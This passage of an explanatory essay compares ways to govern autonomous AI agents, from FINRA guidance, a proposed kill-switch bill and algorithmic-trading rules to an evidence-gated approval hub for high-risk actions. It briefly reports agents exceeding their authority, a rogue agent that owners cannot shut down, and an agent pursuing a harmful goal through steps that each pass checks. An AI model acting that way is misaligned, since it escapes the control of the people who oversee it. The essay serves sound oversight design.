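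FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision, warned in December 2025 that AI agents might act without a person's approval, exceed their authority, or take so many steps that the result would be hard to trace. It created no new rules for agents, but its existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply to a broker's work whether a person or a program does it.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would go much further. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of certain AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day. IDC, a market research firm that sells advice on governing agents, criticises the bill for not defining its test of catastrophic risk and for penalties that would hurt small suppliers most. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends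 in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Some companies might be unable to obey a shutdown order. IDC reports that 35% of security leaders said they couldn't shut down a rogue agent after deployment. But the power to order a shutdown is designed for catastrophes and has little relevance to ordinary ambient systems. No government department would shut down an invoice agent over €48,000, and stopping the agent wouldn't show what it had done.

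### Older rules for trading software

For more than a decade, regulators have dealt with software that acts unprompted. A trading algorithm buys and sells in response to prices, without anyone requesting each order. In 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which it later enforced against Knight Capital. The EU's detailed rules, known as RTS 6, have applied since 2018. The table compares them with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

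| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 | EU AI Act (high-risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Brokers with access to stock exchanges and similar markets | Investment firms that use trading algorithms | Providers and deployers |
| Checks before each action | Automatic limits on the price and size of orders and on total exposure | Automatic limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | None in general, though two people must confirm some biometric matches |
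| Records | A written description of the controls, alongside normal trading records | Who made and approved each software change, and which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order | Automatic logs, with few required contents |
| Stopping | Controls must block orders that break the limits | The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately | A person must be able to interrupt the system |
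| Review | At least once a year, with a certificate from the chief executive | Once a year, in a report that internal audit checks and senior management approves | Continuing monitoring, with no fixed annual review |

The trading rules are stricter on nearly every point, even though the software may be far simpler than a language model. RTS 6 is particularly good on responsibility because it requires firms to be able to connect every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. It also requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. EU supervisors can ask a firm for its algorithms' strategies, limits and controls. High-frequency traders must keep detailed records of their orders for five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

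These rules cover AI agents that trade. An ambient agent that bought shares for an investment firm would need order limits and a way to cancel its orders, whether or not it used a language model. These requirements would not apply if the agent paid the firm's office suppliers instead.

Rule 15c3-5 was in force when Knight's software failed. It didn't prevent the firm's losses, but it gave the SEC a clear standard for judging the firm. Without the rule, the SEC would have had to argue about what a careful broker ought to have done.

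Similar limits would be harder to write for agents in general. A stock order has a price and a quantity, so a program can reject an order for a million shares without knowing the reason for it. The €48,000 payment could have been an ordinary amount for that supplier. A limit on its size would have sent it to a clerk, but only a check on the account could have shown what was wrong. For emails and hiring decisions, it isn't obvious what number a rule should limit.

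### Existing law, new rules or proof before action

Supporters of existing law argue that it already makes organisations responsible for results, however they achieve them. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected frauds. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected this defence, as Reed and colleagues recount. If an ambient system's owner argued that nobody had requested an action, regulators would probably reject that defence too. Jonathan Hall, then a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in November that the problem of delegating work to someone with different aims is much older than AI.

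This approach also covers unlisted uses. A rule against causing foreseeable harm to customers applies to a new kind of agent on the day a bank launches it, with no need to amend an annex.

Holding firms responsible for results is less strict in practice than it sounds. Reed and colleagues point out that regulators are often more lenient with a firm that followed their guidance, and that a severe penalty for one failure is hard to justify because even a good control system only reduces risk. The standard ends up closer to due diligence, and the guidance that would define due diligence for agents is still at an early stage.

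Companies also have an incentive not to monitor their agents closely, because monitoring creates evidence that they knew about a fault, and a company that hardly looks can claim ignorance. Reed and colleagues note that one monitoring report could reveal breaches of several laws at once. A regulator can counter this incentive by treating poor monitoring as a breach in its own right and being more lenient with firms that report their own near-misses.

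Specific rules would tell companies what to record, and inspectors could check whether they had done it. But such rules can easily cover the wrong cases. Reed and colleagues call the AI Act both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, because it sets detailed procedures for listed uses and can't cover uses nobody anticipated. The payments agent is a clear example of under-inclusion. Reed and colleagues also expect detailed procedures to encourage box-ticking, though requiring companies to record who approved a standing instruction would still be useful.

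Reed and colleagues propose keeping most existing law but extending it along the supply chain. Britain can already designate a technology company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and then require it to test its resilience and report incidents. They expect the main model makers to become candidates for this. They also suggest judging an agent by whether it performed at least as well as a person would have. That test works for the €48,000 payment, since a competent clerk would have called the supplier. It works less well for a mistake that a clerk might make once but an agent repeats a thousand times overnight. Microsoft helped to fund their work, but there is no obvious bias in its favour, since it could face more regulation if governments followed their advice.

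*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes regulating the action instead of the agent. Institutions already do this with people. A pharmacist dispenses a controlled drug without examining the doctor's reasoning, but needs a valid prescription from someone licensed to write it. Similarly, an agent could plan as it liked but could not carry out a high-risk action until independent sources had confirmed the necessary facts.

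For the payment, the procedure might work like this:

1. The agent asks a separate program, the hub, for permission to pay €48,000 into a particular account. The hub gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements. The purchasing system confirms that the goods arrived, the bank confirms the account holder's name, and the phone system confirms a call to the supplier's known number. Each statement contains the request number and an expiry time.
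3. The hub checks the signatures, numbers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule: pay only if goods_received ∧ name_matches ∧ call_made. If any statement is missing, it refuses.
4. If the rule allows the payment, the hub either makes it or gives the agent a permission that works only for that payment. It records the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

The phone note would have been worthless here because the agent can't sign for the phone system. The model also produces the auditor's evidence before the money leaves, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. An outsider could check the hub's decision by applying the same rule to the same statements.

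Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges the model's limits. The hub can verify that a source signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. For example, the phone system could confirm that a call took place, but not what anyone said. Facts can change between the check and the payment, a company can write a bad rule, and an agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each pass the check. So far the model has only a proof-of-concept implementation, with worked examples for releasing software and prescribing drugs, and no measured results.

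As with clerks' approvals, the burden depends on how many actions need evidence. A law that required evidence for every tool call would make most agents useless. Requiring it only for new bank accounts would have stopped the theft with little extra work.

This approach seems the most promising for serious actions that are hard to reverse. The trading rules offer a precedent, since they already require automatic checks before each order, but the broker runs those checks itself, whereas Salfeld-Nebgen would have independent sources supply the facts. Existing law would still have to determine who pays if the evidence is false. Lawmakers would also have to list the actions that count, which is a version of the AI Act's problem. If they exempted payments below €10,000, for example, thieves could stay under the limit by asking for five payments of €9,600.
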